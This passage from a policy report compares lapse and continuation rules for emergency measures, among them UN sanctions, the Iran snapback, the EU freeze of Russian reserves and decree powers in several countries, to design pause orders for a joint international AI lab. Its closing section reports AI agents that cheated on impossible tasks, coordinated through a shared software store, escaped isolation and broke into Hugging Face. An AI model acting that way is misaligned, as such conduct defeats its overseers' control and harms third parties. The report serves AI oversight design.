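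If UN Security Council sanctions have an end date, a permanent member cannot keep them in force indefinitely by vetoing their removal (the "reverse veto"), but it can end them by vetoing their renewal. In August 2023, 13 of the Council's 15 members voted to renew sanctions on Mali, but Russia vetoed the renewal and the sanctions ended.

Seven months later Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea, again against 13 votes in favour. The panel's mandate had an end date, so it closed at the end of April 2024. The sanctions had no end date, so they stayed in force, and Russia could not end them on its own. This comparison is unusually clean because the country, the Council and the dispute were the same and only the default differed. It also shows that a measure can stay in force after the body that monitors compliance has closed.

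Even if no state vetoes a time-limited measure, its supporters need enough votes each time it comes up for renewal. In *Political Divides Drive a Reassessment of UN Sanctions*, Crisis Group expected the United States and its allies to struggle to win the nine votes needed for disputed sanctions from 2025, when Pakistan would take Japan's seat, unless they compromised more on the texts.

### Iran and the snapback

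In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties to the deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), were the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Germany and the EU. The Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, which provided for ending the sanctions imposed by six earlier resolutions. But governments that feared Iran would cheat could not be sure that the Council would vote for sanctions again, since Russia or China might veto them. The negotiators therefore wanted a way to restore the old sanctions that, as Just Security puts it, "cannot be blocked".

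Under their solution, known as the snapback, any state in the deal could notify the Council that it believed another was significantly failing to keep its commitments. The old sanctions would then return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that resolution, so the reverse veto now helped whoever wanted to end the relief. If no member proposed a resolution within ten days, the Council's president had to do so, which prevented a friendly president from keeping the matter from a vote.

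The relief thus stood as long as nobody complained, but after a complaint it lapsed unless the Council confirmed it. One of the two variants of the European Community's 1987 rules for safeguard measures seems to have worked similarly.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the snapback on 28 August 2025. Their letter, summarised in Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), put Iran's stock of enriched uranium at over 8,400 kilograms, more than 40 times the agreed limit. The right to restore the sanctions would end on 18 October, when Resolution 2231 expired. Security Council Report (2025) also noted that starting in August would finish the process before Russia took over the Council's presidency in October.

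The three governments had offered a postponement if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. The 30-day deadline prompted intense diplomacy, and Iran reached an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency on resuming cooperation. The Europeans found it too weak, apparently because it set Iran no deadlines and nobody could verify it in time, and the 30 days ended without a settlement.

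The Council voted twice. The first vote was on a draft that would have kept the old sanctions lifted, which South Korea submitted as Council president because the procedure required it. On 19 September four members voted in favour (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. China and Russia then proposed extending Resolution 2231 for six months, until 18 April 2026, to allow more time for talks. Every member voted the same way on that proposal on 26 September, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*.

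Each draft got four votes, five short of the number required, so it failed without a veto. The default still decided the outcome. If the sanctions could have returned only by a new resolution, the nine members that opposed the relief would have had just enough votes to pass one, but either Russia or China could have vetoed it.

That comparison assumes all nine would have voted for sanctions, which is uncertain. Slovenia wanted any extension to come with precise conditions, and Sierra Leone objected that the second draft contained no concrete steps with dates. Some governments may have found it easier to reject a weak text than to propose sanctions themselves.

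### Did the sanctions come back?

The Europeans say the sanctions returned on 28 September 2025, but Russia, China and Iran say the sanctions never returned and ended for good when Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October. In a joint letter to the head of the atomic energy agency, China, Iran and Russia (2025) called the trigger "legally and procedurally flawed".

Russia, China and Iran argued that the notification was invalid because the parties had never completed the nuclear deal's own dispute procedure, as Sedehi (2026) explains in *UN Sanctions on Iran*. The Europeans had opened this procedure in 2020. It began in a commission of the parties and could go on to their foreign ministers and an advisory board. According to Galbraith, it could take up to 35 days, unless the parties agreed to extend it, before the 30 days in the Council began. Russia, China and Iran also argued that the Europeans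 had not negotiated in good faith, and that they could not claim rights under the deal because they had broken their own promises to protect trade with Iran.

The British representative replied that Resolution 2231 required only a notification from a participant that believed there was a serious failure. The operative paragraph does require only that, but the deal is annexed to the resolution, so the objection based on the deal's dispute procedure is harder to dismiss than the others. Sedehi points out that the Europeans once used the same argument against Iran, when Iran cut back its commitments without completing that procedure. The argument about broken promises looks weaker, because the International Court of Justice has generally been cautious about claims that a party loses its rights through its own misconduct.

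The United States had made an earlier attempt to trigger the snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. It relied on the fact that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant (Völkerrechtsblog, 2020). Britain, France and Germany wrote that an American snapback "would be incapable of legal effect", as Crisis Group reported, and Russia and China objected too. Most governments ignored the claim, and the Biden administration withdrew it in February 2021. The mechanism was supposed to work automatically, but in both 2020 and 2025 its effect depended on how many governments accepted that it had been properly triggered.

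Acceptance was wider in 2025, though far from complete. By February 2026 the UN's website listed the sanctions as restored, and Russia had asked for the notice to be removed. Sedehi explains that the committee supervising the sanctions takes decisions only if no member objects within ten days, and that even its agenda needs consensus. So although the snapback prevented Russia and China from vetoing the sanctions' return, they can still stop the committee from adding names or dealing with violations. They can also block a new panel of experts.

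### Letting one state pull the trigger

Galbraith, writing in 2015 just after the Council adopted Resolution 2231, uses the term "trigger termination" for a clause of this kind, which lets someone other than the Council end all or part of a resolution. Each has an activator, a standard the activator must apply, and a delay before the termination takes effect. The Council had used a few before, but in those the activator was the UN secretary-general and the standard was fairly specific. Certain sanctions on the Taliban, for instance, were to end once the secretary-general reported that they had handed over Osama bin Laden. Under Resolution 2231, the activator was any one of seven states (in theory including Iran), the standard was that state's belief that there had been a significant failure, and the delay was 30 days.

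Galbraith argues that such clauses make governments more willing to agree to a measure. A doubtful state can accept a measure if it knows it can get out, and those who carry the measure out will listen to a state that could end it. The trigger can be useful even if nobody uses it. Using it may do serious political damage or make states rush. For example, states with authority to use force may fight harder to reach their goals if they learn that the authority will end in 60 days.

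The risk is that one state will use its power arbitrarily. Galbraith thought that Resolution 2231 guarded against this "with little room to spare", because even a loose test of belief requires the belief to be honest. If the belief was plainly dishonest, other states could treat the trigger as void and refuse to restore the sanctions. Russia and China did refuse in 2025, although mainly on the grounds of procedure and the Europeans' conduct. Galbraith thought the low threshold was worth its drawbacks for the Iran deal but wanted higher ones in most other cases. When a powerful party can trigger the end of a measure, a demanding standard or a longer delay can compensate. Two permanent members acting together, with a specific test and a two-month delay, might end a measure about as readily as a secretary-general with wide discretion and a one-week delay.

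For a joint lab, a snapback might be most useful for ending a pause. Suppose the director has stopped a training run, and the engineers propose to restart it with the model cut off from outside networks. Six of the 15 states suspect that the lab will quietly reconnect it. The treaty could let any three members restore the pause if the logs recorded a connection, unless eight voted within a week to keep training. Cautious states could then agree to a restart they would otherwise resist. But this right should not expire early. The Europeans had to use theirs before 18 October or lose it, and states with a 90-day right to restore a pause would face the same pressure to use it as day 90 approached.

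### Russia's frozen reserves

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the EU froze the Russian central bank reserves held on its territory. They are worth up to €210 billion, and most are at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments. The freeze was part of the EU's foreign-policy sanctions, so all 27 governments had to agree to renew it every six months, and any one of them could end it by refusing.

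Hungary used that position to bargain. In January 2025 it held up the renewal of the economic sanctions, which included the freeze, until the European Commission gave assurances about energy supplies. Two months later it objected to renewing a separate list of sanctioned people, and the EU removed several names. A 2024 plan to renew the economic sanctions every 36 months instead of every six also needed unanimity, and Hungary delayed it. The concessions were modest, and the governments renewed the freeze every time. But the risk of a single refusal mattered more once the EU wanted to raise money for Ukraine against the frozen assets. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, describes the fear that one veto would force the EU to return the assets to Russia.

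On 12 December 2025 the EU governments adopted a second freeze, with no expiry date. They based it on Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers economic emergencies and allows a decision by qualified majority (15 of the 27 states, with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population). Hungary and Slovakia voted against.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) sets three conditions for ending the freeze, and all of them must be met:

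- Russia has stopped its war against Ukraine.
- Russia has paid enough reparations for Ukraine to rebuild without economic or financial harm to the EU.
- Russia's actions in the war have objectively ceased to pose a serious risk of severe difficulties for the EU economy.

The governments can wind down the freeze only by amending the regulation on a proposal from the Commission. The regulation does not specify the majority needed, and press accounts have differed, but a qualified majority is enough under its legal basis. Kreilinger (2025) reaches the same conclusion in *Article 122 TFEU*. The Commission must review the freeze every year, starting by 31 December 2026.

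Before December 2025, one state could end the freeze against the wishes of the other 26. Now four states with more than 35 per cent of the EU's population can keep it in place against the wishes of the other 23, and the Commission can keep it in place by proposing nothing. Under one provision, the measures "shall cease to apply" when the conditions are met, but the next provision leaves the winding down to the governments. The text leaves unclear what happens if Russia meets the conditions and the governments fail to act.

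The EU changed both the default and the majority required, but it could have kept the expiry date and changed only the majority. If 15 states with 65 per cent of the population had been able to renew the freeze every six months, Hungary and Slovakia could not have ended it alone. The experience is therefore much better evidence against unanimity than against expiry dates. Lenders might still have preferred a freeze that needed no renewal, since even a large majority can shrink.

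### Objections in court and out of it

The change of legal basis has drawn more criticism than the freeze itself. Til Leichsenring and Julia Popp argue in Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) that an asset freeze is a typical foreign-policy sanction and that the new text is virtually identical to the old one. The EU treaties protect foreign policy from being decided under other procedures, and Leichsenring and Popp think the Commission's real aim was to avoid a veto. They also note that several earlier emergency measures adopted under Article 122 because of the war had time limits.

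The European Commission had defended the legal basis in its original proposal, arguing that the new freeze would complement the sanctions but serve a different aim, protecting economic stability. According to the regulation, Russia has weak public finances, so it would probably spend any returned money on the war and on sabotage in Europe, which would damage trade and raise government spending. A reader of the Verfassungsblog article replied that the EU's highest court has not yet interpreted the protective clause in its current form. Leichsenring responded that the court looks to a measure's main purpose, and that this measure's main purpose is foreign policy.

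Kreilinger reports that Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta let the measure pass but put on record that it should not become a precedent for avoiding unanimity. Kreilinger also warns that outvoted states could retaliate by vetoing other decisions that still require unanimity.

Russia's central bank sued in the EU's General Court on 27 February 2026 over the regulation freezing its assets (Interfax, *CBR challenges regulation blocking its assets in EU court*, 2026). The bank's grounds include property rights, access to justice, the immunity of state property and the claim that the treaties required a unanimous vote (O'Kane, *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets*, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled yet. Leichsenring and Popp think Russia is unlikely to win but consider a challenge by an outvoted member state more dangerous.

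Hungary has already lost a related case about a different measure. Euronews' *EU court dismisses Hungary's challenge to Russian asset aid* (2026) reported in September that the General Court had rejected Hungary's attempt to stop the EU from using profits from the frozen assets to support Ukraine. Ancsy's *Elutasította a befagyasztott orosz vagyon felhasználását célzó uniós kezdeményezést támadó magyar keresetet* (2026) recounts that the court held it had no power to review a decision so closely tied to strategic foreign-policy choices. The governments avoided Hungary's veto by presenting the new freeze as economic policy, but this may also have made it easier for judges to examine their decision.

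### Orders that no state has voted for

All these measures began with a vote by the states. At least nine members of the Security Council had supported the sanctions on Iraq that the United States later preserved, and all 27 EU governments had consented to the first freeze of Russia's reserves. A director's emergency order starts with one person's decision, so a reverse veto would be harder to justify in a joint lab. One state could keep in force an order that the other 14 had opposed from the beginning.

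The comparison is closer once the council has confirmed an order. If eight states vote for a pause and it then continues until eight vote to end it, the states have adopted it much as the Security Council adopts sanctions. The founders could decide separately whether a confirmed order should need renewing. Bargaining like Hungary's would be less of a threat in the council than in the EU, because if renewal takes eight votes, a single holdout can demand concessions only when exactly seven of the other 14 states support the order.

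The comparison is also limited because a lab might have only hours before a dangerous model did serious damage. A government can usually survive another month of sanctions while diplomats argue, and the Iran deal's 30 days were short by Security Council standards. If a pause can lapse, the lab's council may need to vote while its members still disagree about the facts.

A dispute like the one over Iran would be especially awkward in a laboratory, because governments can apply different versions of the same sanctions for years, but a training run is either on or off. If the director believes that a pause is still in force and the state hosting the computers believes that it has lapsed, the engineers will receive contradictory instructions. The treaty should name someone other than the director who can certify, within hours, whether a challenge was valid and whether the order still stands.

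## What do national emergency laws show about each default?

Like a lab director issuing an emergency order, a government that issues an emergency decree acts before any representative body has voted. Some governments have issued hundreds of these decrees, so there is a long record of how legislatures behave under each default. In Italy, decrees lapse unless parliament approves them, while in Argentina they stand until Congress rejects them. The United States has laws of both kinds, and South Korea's constitution sets out both rules in consecutive articles.

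### Italian decrees that kept coming back

Article 77 of Italy's constitution lets the government issue a decree-law, which immediately has the force of an ordinary law. Parliament then has 60 days to convert it into a permanent law. If parliament does not, the decree loses its effect retroactively. This rule is stricter than the lapse rules in the tin and rubber agreements, which ended a halt but did not undo it.

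Italian governments avoided the deadline by reissuing the same decree. The new decree took effect as the old one lapsed, and it usually included a clause preserving whatever people had done under the old one. Between the spring of 1994 and the spring of 1996, governments issued about 700 decree-laws, or nearly 30 a month. Most of them repeated decrees that had lapsed, and parliament converted only about 120 into law.

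A 1988 statute forbade the government to renew a decree once either chamber had voted against converting it. But the government could keep renewing a decree for years if parliament never voted on it. Italy's written lapse rule had become a continuation rule, under which a decree stood until either chamber voted it down.

Kreppel, in *Executive-Legislative Relations and Legislative Agenda Setting in Italy*, attributes the growth of decrees in Italy to the opposition's strength in parliament. The opposition could get its own proposals onto the agenda and block the government's, so governments used decrees for ordinary legislation. Under either default, a lab director whose routine proposals wait months for a vote would be tempted to issue them as emergency orders.

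The Constitutional Court stopped the practice in October 1996 with judgment 360, in a case about waste-recycling rules that governments had kept in force by decree since 1993. The court held that a government may not reissue a lapsed decree with essentially the same content unless new and extraordinary reasons justify it. The number of decree-laws then fell sharply, to 216 in the 2001–2006 parliament, or fewer than four a month. Parliament converted about 200 of them.

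Under the same 60-day default, parliament converted about 17 per cent of decrees in one period and over 90 per cent in another. The comparison exaggerates the change, because a decree that the government reissued nine times before parliament converted it counts as nine failures and one success. Italy also changed its electoral system in 1993, and later governments had firmer majorities, which may explain some of the rise. But the fall in the number of decrees is hard to explain without the judgment, since most of the earlier decrees were reissues.

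Simoncini (2006), in *Tendenze recenti della decretazione d'urgenza in Italia*, calls the judgment "historic" but also problematic. One problem is that the court let parliament cure the defect by converting a reissued decree into law. Another is that governments could turn to delegated legislation, in which parliament authorises them in advance to write a law themselves. Governments relied on it more after the ruling, which, as Kreppel notes, had at first looked like a victory for parliament. A lab's director might similarly stop issuing emergency orders and ask the council for a broad standing mandate.

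Cancelling an order retroactively, as Article 77 does, works better for a tax than for an order about a running model, whose effects a later vote can't undo. A retroactive lapse could still settle financial questions, such as whether the lab owes damages for a contract it broke while the order was in force.

### Two rejections out of 458

Argentina's president can issue decrees of necessity and urgency, which also have the force of law. Under Law 26.122 of 2006, a decree stays in force until both chambers of Congress reject it, with no deadline. *Modificación de la Ley 26.122* (Santiago, Vivacqua and Nolazco, 2025) counts 458 such decrees between the passage of that law and September 2025. A chamber rejected a decree six times, but both chambers rejected the same decree only twice, which is less than half of one per cent of the total.

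One of the two decrees, in 2024, gave the intelligence service an extra 100 billion pesos. The other, which Congress struck down in 2025, declared merchant shipping an essential service, according to El Cronista's *Se formalizó el rechazo del Congreso a un DNU* (2025). Congress may have been content with many of the remaining 456, and the president's allies controlled at least one chamber for much of the period. But a president needs only a simple majority in one chamber to keep a decree, according to El Cronista's *Límite a los DNU* (2025), and the decree also stands if one chamber never votes on it.

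President Javier Milei's decree 70/2023 has survived in this way. He issued it in December 2023, ten days after taking office, to deregulate large parts of the economy. The Senate rejected it in March 2024 by 42 votes to 25, with four abstentions. The 257-member Chamber of Deputies did not take it up, although opponents there started with at least 110 votes for rejection, according to El Heraldo's *El Senado rechazó la validez del mega DNU de Milei*.

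The opposition called a session for 15 October 2026 to complete the repeal of DNU 70. It needed 129 deputies to attend, and 121 came. Muñoz (2026), in *Ocho bancas salvaron al DNU 70 en Diputados*, reports that Milei's party stayed away on the government's orders. Several deputies with ties to provincial governors who were negotiating with the government also stayed away. That morning, Millenaar (2026), in *Con el quórum en duda, la oposición buscará derogar el DNU 70*, had put the government's side at about 120 deputies. If all of them stayed away, about 16 others did too, and their absence kept the decree in force without any of them having to vote for it.

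Supporters of the lapse rule fear this kind of absence. But the threat of a vote did win a concession. Millenaar explains that the decree had removed limits on land sales to foreigners, and that the day before the session the government agreed with its allies to add a cap to its own property bill, to draw support away from the session. The Supreme Court had also intervened. M24Digital's *Ley de Tierras* (2026) reported that on 9 October the court provisionally suspended the article that repealed the land limits, without deciding whether the repeal was constitutional.

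Opponents have also tried to change the default. In September 2025 the Senate passed a bill under which a decree would end after 90 days unless both chambers approved it, or sooner if either rejected it. Under that bill, the Senate's vote against decree 70/2023 would have ended it within three months of its publication. The bill also limited each decree to a single subject. Santiago and colleagues welcomed this limit and the deadline as clear improvements, but warned that the reform would work only if parties judged it without regard to who was in government.

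In October 2025 the deputies approved the bill by 140 votes to 80, with 17 abstentions, but rejected its central article, as El Cronista's *Triunfo inesperado de LLA* reported. That article contained the 90-day limit and let a single chamber reject a decree. The article fell short of the required majority of all 257 members, and the bill went back to the Senate. Milei's office had already announced a veto.

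The reform was still pending in February 2026, when Universidad Austral's *En el transcurso del receso legislativo, el Poder Ejecutivo dictó la misma* (2026) called on Congress to pass it. Milei issued 35 decrees of necessity and urgency in 2025, a year with 13 new laws. He issued 11 between the start of the legislative recess on 1 December and early February, including two already counted in the 2025 total. Two of the 11 dealt with wildfires in the south. Another gave him permission to travel abroad, to sign a trade agreement and attend the Davos forum, until Congress passed the usual law on presidential travel.

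Italian governments issued more decrees in two years under a lapse rule than Argentine presidents did in 19 years under a continuation rule, so the continuation rule alone does not explain why executives govern by decree. Before 1996, an Italian government lost little when a decree lapsed, and Argentine presidents have rarely had to worry that the legislature would reject one. In both systems, the executive could keep a decree in force while the legislature did nothing.

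### How American emergencies came to last

In 1973 a Senate committee found that four outdated national emergencies were still in effect, including one President Roosevelt declared over the banks in 1933. Little's history of the subject describes how this finding led to the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended all four and set a procedure for new ones. Declaring an emergency gives the president special powers under many other laws. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* mentions that one of these laws lets the president waive rules on dumping garbage at sea.

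Under the US National Emergencies Act, an emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the president issues a notice in the preceding 90 days to continue it, according to the text on GovInfo, the US government's publishing service. The president, who declares the emergency, therefore also decides whether it continues. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists its latest continuation in November 2025, 46 years later. A lab treaty that let the director renew an order by signing a notice would likewise give member states no control over its renewal.

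Congress originally had a stronger check. Niskanen Center's *There's bipartisan consensus on reforming the national emergency system* explains that any member could use a fast procedure to bring a concurrent resolution to the floor. Such a resolution passes with a simple majority in each chamber. INS v. Chadha, the 1983 Supreme Court ruling behind Lauenroth's argument for sunsets, ended this check because concurrent resolutions do not go to the president. Two years later Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

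In 2019, President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. Both chambers voted to end it, the Senate by 59 votes to 41. Under the 1976 rule, those votes would have ended the emergency. Instead, Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House vote to override him, 248 to 181, fell 38 votes short of two-thirds. Congress tried again that autumn and failed in the same way.

Presidents have declared roughly 90 emergencies under the Act, and about half remain in force. Congress has ended one, the Covid-19 emergency, through a resolution that President Biden signed in April 2023. His administration had already planned to let that emergency expire a month later. Most of the surviving emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments or individuals, which few members of Congress want to lift, so the number of emergencies is weak evidence of how many Congress would have stopped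 under a different rule. The border vote is better evidence, because majorities of both chambers voted to end that emergency.

The Act also requires regular review. Every six months, according to the text on GovInfo, each chamber "shall meet to consider a vote" on whether to end the emergency. Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* notes that this wording suggests a vote in each six-month period, but that in practice both chambers seem to have read it as permission to vote if a member proposes a resolution. Legislators have had little reason to read the duty more strictly, since an emergency continues whether or not they vote. A rule that lets a lab's emergency orders stand unless revoked would need something like the Iran snapback's compulsory resolution to ensure that a vote takes place.

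Some members of Congress want to reverse the default. The *Article One Act*, a June 2026 bill (Office of Rep. Roy, 2026), would let a president renew an emergency only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving the renewal. To continue an emergency, a president would then need majorities in both chambers, whereas today a president needs only one-third of either chamber to sustain a veto of a resolution ending it.

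### Tariffs with a 150-day limit

American trade law provided a test of a true lapse rule in 2026. In 2025 Trump had used emergency powers to impose tariffs on imports from almost every country. Those tariffs had no expiry date, as *Court of International Trade Holds Section 122 Tariffs Unlawful* (2026) points out, and they lasted until the Supreme Court struck them down on 20 February 2026. On the same day Trump turned to Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows a tariff of up to 15 per cent for 150 days, and set the rate at 10 per cent. Only Congress can extend the tariff. No president had used the section before, according to Gibson Dunn's *Section 122 Global Tariffs Invalidated by the Court of International Trade* (2026).

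Importers and several states sued. On 7 May the trade court ruled two to one that the tariffs exceeded the president's authority, but it gave relief to only three importers, and an appeal court suspended that relief five days later. BRG's *Beyond the Surcharge* (2026) explains that the government therefore kept collecting the tariffs. Everyone else who paid them had to wait for them to expire.

A week before the deadline, Wiseman (2026) reported in *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall* that an extension was unlikely, because voters were unhappy about the cost of living and the midterm elections were close. Congress did not extend the tariffs, and they expired just after midnight on 24 July. The lapse rule worked in the narrow sense that opponents did not have to win a vote in either chamber or overcome a veto.

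New tariffs took effect at the same moment. Rates of 10 to 12.5 per cent applied to 60 trading partners that supply 99 per cent of American imports, according to ABC News' *Trump imposes double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries* (2026). The administration based the tariffs on Section 301 of the same Act, which has no 150-day limit, and accused those partners of failing to keep out goods made with forced labour. Richard Neal, a senior Democrat in the House, called this justification "too convenient to be taken seriously". The headline of Bloomberg's *Trump extends 10% tariff baseline in broad use of trade powers* (2026) described the new tariffs as an extension of the old ones.

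Cole's criticism of Ackerman's escalator, that officials can avoid a limit by using an overlapping power, fits this case well. But the deadline still had some use. Section 301 requires a finding about each country's conduct, so the administration had to publish a proposal in June and consider replies. In the meantime, some governments tightened their rules on forced labour and got a lower rate. India's fell from 12.5 to 10 per cent. A director who had to replace a lapsed order with an ordinary decision would likewise have to follow the ordinary procedure, which may be worthwhile even if the model stays switched off throughout.

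### A vote at one in the morning

Under Article 76 of South Korea's constitution, the president may issue emergency orders with the force of law in a war or a grave economic crisis, when there is no time to convene the National Assembly. The president must then promptly ask the Assembly for approval. If the Assembly refuses, the order lapses and any law it changed is restored. President Kim Young-sam used this power in August 1993 to ban financial accounts under false names, and the Assembly approved the order a week later. Acting first had an advantage because a long public debate would have given people time to move hidden money.

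Martial law, under Article 77, has the opposite default. The president must notify the Assembly without delay but does not need its approval. Martial law continues until a majority of all members demands its end, and the president must then comply. The Assembly has 300 members, so ending martial law takes 151 votes, and a member who can't reach the chamber has the same effect on the result as one who votes to keep it.

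South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law at about half past ten on the night of 3 December 2024. A military decree banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's. Police closed the gates of the Assembly compound, and soldiers arrived by helicopter and broke into the main building. Legislators, including the speaker, climbed over the fence, while their staff piled furniture against the doors to hold the soldiers back. At about one in the morning, the 190 members who had got inside, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted unanimously to demand an end to martial law.

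The continuation rule gave Yoon a reason to keep legislators out of the building that night. If 40 of the 190 had failed to get in, martial law would have stood. If martial law had instead needed the Assembly's approval by the next morning, a blockade would have made it lapse, at least in law. A president willing to send soldiers into parliament might have ignored the lapse too, but the officers would have had a simple reason to withdraw.

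A lab's director is unlikely to command troops, but may run the secure network over which delegates meet, hold the logs they need to see, and decide who may enter the site. If orders stand unless the council revokes them, somebody else should probably control the network, the logs and access to the site. South Korea, where martial law stands unless the National Assembly votes to lift it, took a similar precaution in July 2025, when the Assembly amended the martial law statute to forbid soldiers and police to enter its grounds without the speaker's permission.

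The vote also did not end martial law, because Yoon himself had to lift it. He did so only at about 4:30 a.m., about three and a half hours later. Prosecutors alleged that he had told a commander during the night that he could declare martial law a second or third time. Until he lifted it, soldiers had to decide whom to obey. A lab treaty could spare engineers that choice by making a revocation take effect as soon as the council votes and sending them notice directly.

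The first attempt to impeach Yoon failed on 7 December. Impeachment needed 200 votes, but most of his party walked out and only 195 members voted. A week later, 204 members voted to impeach him. The Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office in April 2025, and in February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection.

South Korea is the best evidence from national law that a continuation rule can work quickly. A majority of the legislature ended an order within hours, which no legislature in the other three countries has done. But conditions were favourable. Opposition parties held 192 of the 300 seats, nearly all legislators were in or near the capital, and the declaration was so extreme that members of the president's own party voted against it. Crowds outside the Assembly also slowed the soldiers.

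### More countries, weaker answers

Four countries are too few to separate the effect of the default from the effects of their other differences. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared emergency provisions across many more countries in *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022). They note that nine out of ten constitutions contain such provisions, and ask whether the provisions help governments cope with natural disasters. They used an index of how much extra power an emergency gives the executive and how easily the executive can declare one.

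Bjørnskov and Voigt found that, in disasters of similar severity, more people died where the constitution gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency. The easier it was to declare an emergency, the worse the effect. They had not expected this. They thought the most plausible explanation was that some governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power, and so put less effort into saving people.

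A requirement for legislative approval makes an emergency harder to declare, so the finding gives some support to the lapse rule. The support is indirect because an index that combines several features of a constitution can't isolate what happens when a legislature stays silent. Countries with weak public services may also be the ones that write generous emergency powers. The result does count against the assumption that broader emergency powers for the executive must at least save lives. For a lab, it is mainly relevant to how broad the director's powers should be. An order that takes control of the member states' computers would offer far more opportunities for a power grab than a pause on one training run.

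Some countries have used expiry dates for decades without ending their emergencies. Johnson's *Permanent Emergency* describes how Israel has been in a state of emergency since 1948, which its parliament and government regularly extend. Emergency regulations there lapse after three months unless parliament extends them, but renewal has become routine, and officials have used emergency powers for matters unrelated to security. France's emergency ended in 2017, but parliament first wrote several of the emergency powers into permanent law, including powers to restrict people's movements and close places of worship.

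Johnson blames constitutional design, arguing that drafters specify in detail how emergencies begin but assume that they will end. This explanation is only partly convincing for Israel and France, where the constitution or statute set an end date and elected majorities chose to extend the emergency. Israel's parliament may have believed that the danger continued. A lapse rule can force another vote, but the measure will continue if the majority still wants it.

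### Parties, voters and judges

Party loyalty explains much of the inaction in these records. Argentine deputies stayed away because their party told them to, and most of Trump's party in Congress voted to sustain the veto. No bloc of states on a lab's council would owe its seats to the director, so an unpopular order might have fewer defenders there than a president's decree has in a legislature. The 2-in-458 record therefore poorly predicts how often a council would revoke orders.

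But states can depend on a director in other ways. The deputies who kept decree 70/2023 in force included some whose provincial governors were negotiating with the national government. A member state that is waiting for the director to allocate computing time, or to approve its companies' access to a model, would have a similar reason to miss a vote. Founders who want a continuation rule to work would do well to give these decisions to someone other than the director.

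Courts imposed many of the limits that the voting rules had failed to impose. The Italian legislature tolerated reissued decrees for years before judges stopped them, and American judges struck down the emergency tariffs after Congress had failed to end them. Argentina's Supreme Court suspended one article of a decree that the deputies couldn't assemble to discuss. Each of these courts already existed, had jurisdiction and could expect officials to obey. A joint lab would have to create a tribunal or use an existing one, and that tribunal would have to rule quickly. The case over a waste-recycling decree took two years, which would be too slow for a dispute over a model that is already running.

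Elections also affect whether legislatures check emergency powers. Yoon faced a hostile Assembly because voters had elected one eight months earlier, and American legislators had the midterms in mind when the tariffs expired. Public opinion will not change which states sit on a lab's council, although it may change the governments that instruct the delegates. If a majority of founding states accepts a director's overreach, the others cannot wait for an election to replace that majority. They could only leave the lab, and could lose their investment and their access to its models by doing so.

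## How long should states have to decide?

The rubber council had to meet within 10 days of an emergency halt, and the tin council within 14. MIRI's draft treaty gives its two governments 30 days to approve a changed limit. The commodity councils mostly had to judge prices and bank balances, but a lab's council would have to find out what a model had been doing and whether the model could do it again. Two incidents from July 2026 suggest how long that might take.

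### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but many had impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through a software store they could all reach, and that about 700 joined the attack. The three investigated for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, with help from the safety group Redwood Research.

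The table combines their timeline with dates from OpenAI's technical report. It counts days from 19 July, when an alert led OpenAI to stop the tests.

| Date | Days from alert | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | 22 before | An alert reveals agents probing OpenAI's internal network; staff let the test run continue |
| 5 July | 14 before | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of the software store, and shuts it down |
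| 7 July | 12 before | OpenAI resumes the tests with a rebuilt store |
| 8 July | 11 before | Agents get back onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | 8 to 6 before | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | 3 before | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19 July | 0 | A new alert arrives, and OpenAI starts stopping the tests |
| 20 July | 1 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
| 21 July | 2 | OpenAI tells the public |
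| 29 July | 10 | OpenAI and METR agree on an investigation, which starts that evening |
| 1 August | 13 | The investigators' first draft reaches no confident conclusions |
| 7 August | 19 | Their second draft warns that they may be missing important events |
| 15–16 August | 27 to 28 | The investigators work with nearly complete records |
| 19 August | 31 | They send OpenAI a much-revised draft |
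| 26 August | 38 | OpenAI and the investigators publish their reports |

A team inside OpenAI noticed some of the agents' messages and unauthorised internet access in late May. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the messages were. They had the known weaknesses repaired within two days and restarted the tests, and the agents soon found another way out. A council that had to vote within two days might also let tests restart too soon, because engineers could truthfully tell it that they had repaired the known weaknesses.

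### What a council could have known

Suppose these agents had belonged to a joint lab, and its director had paused them on 19 July. After three days, the council could have known that the lab's own models had carried out the break-in, which test they had been taking and how they had reached the internet, because OpenAI (2026) published all of this on 21 July. Hugging Face could not yet identify the model behind the attack when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July.

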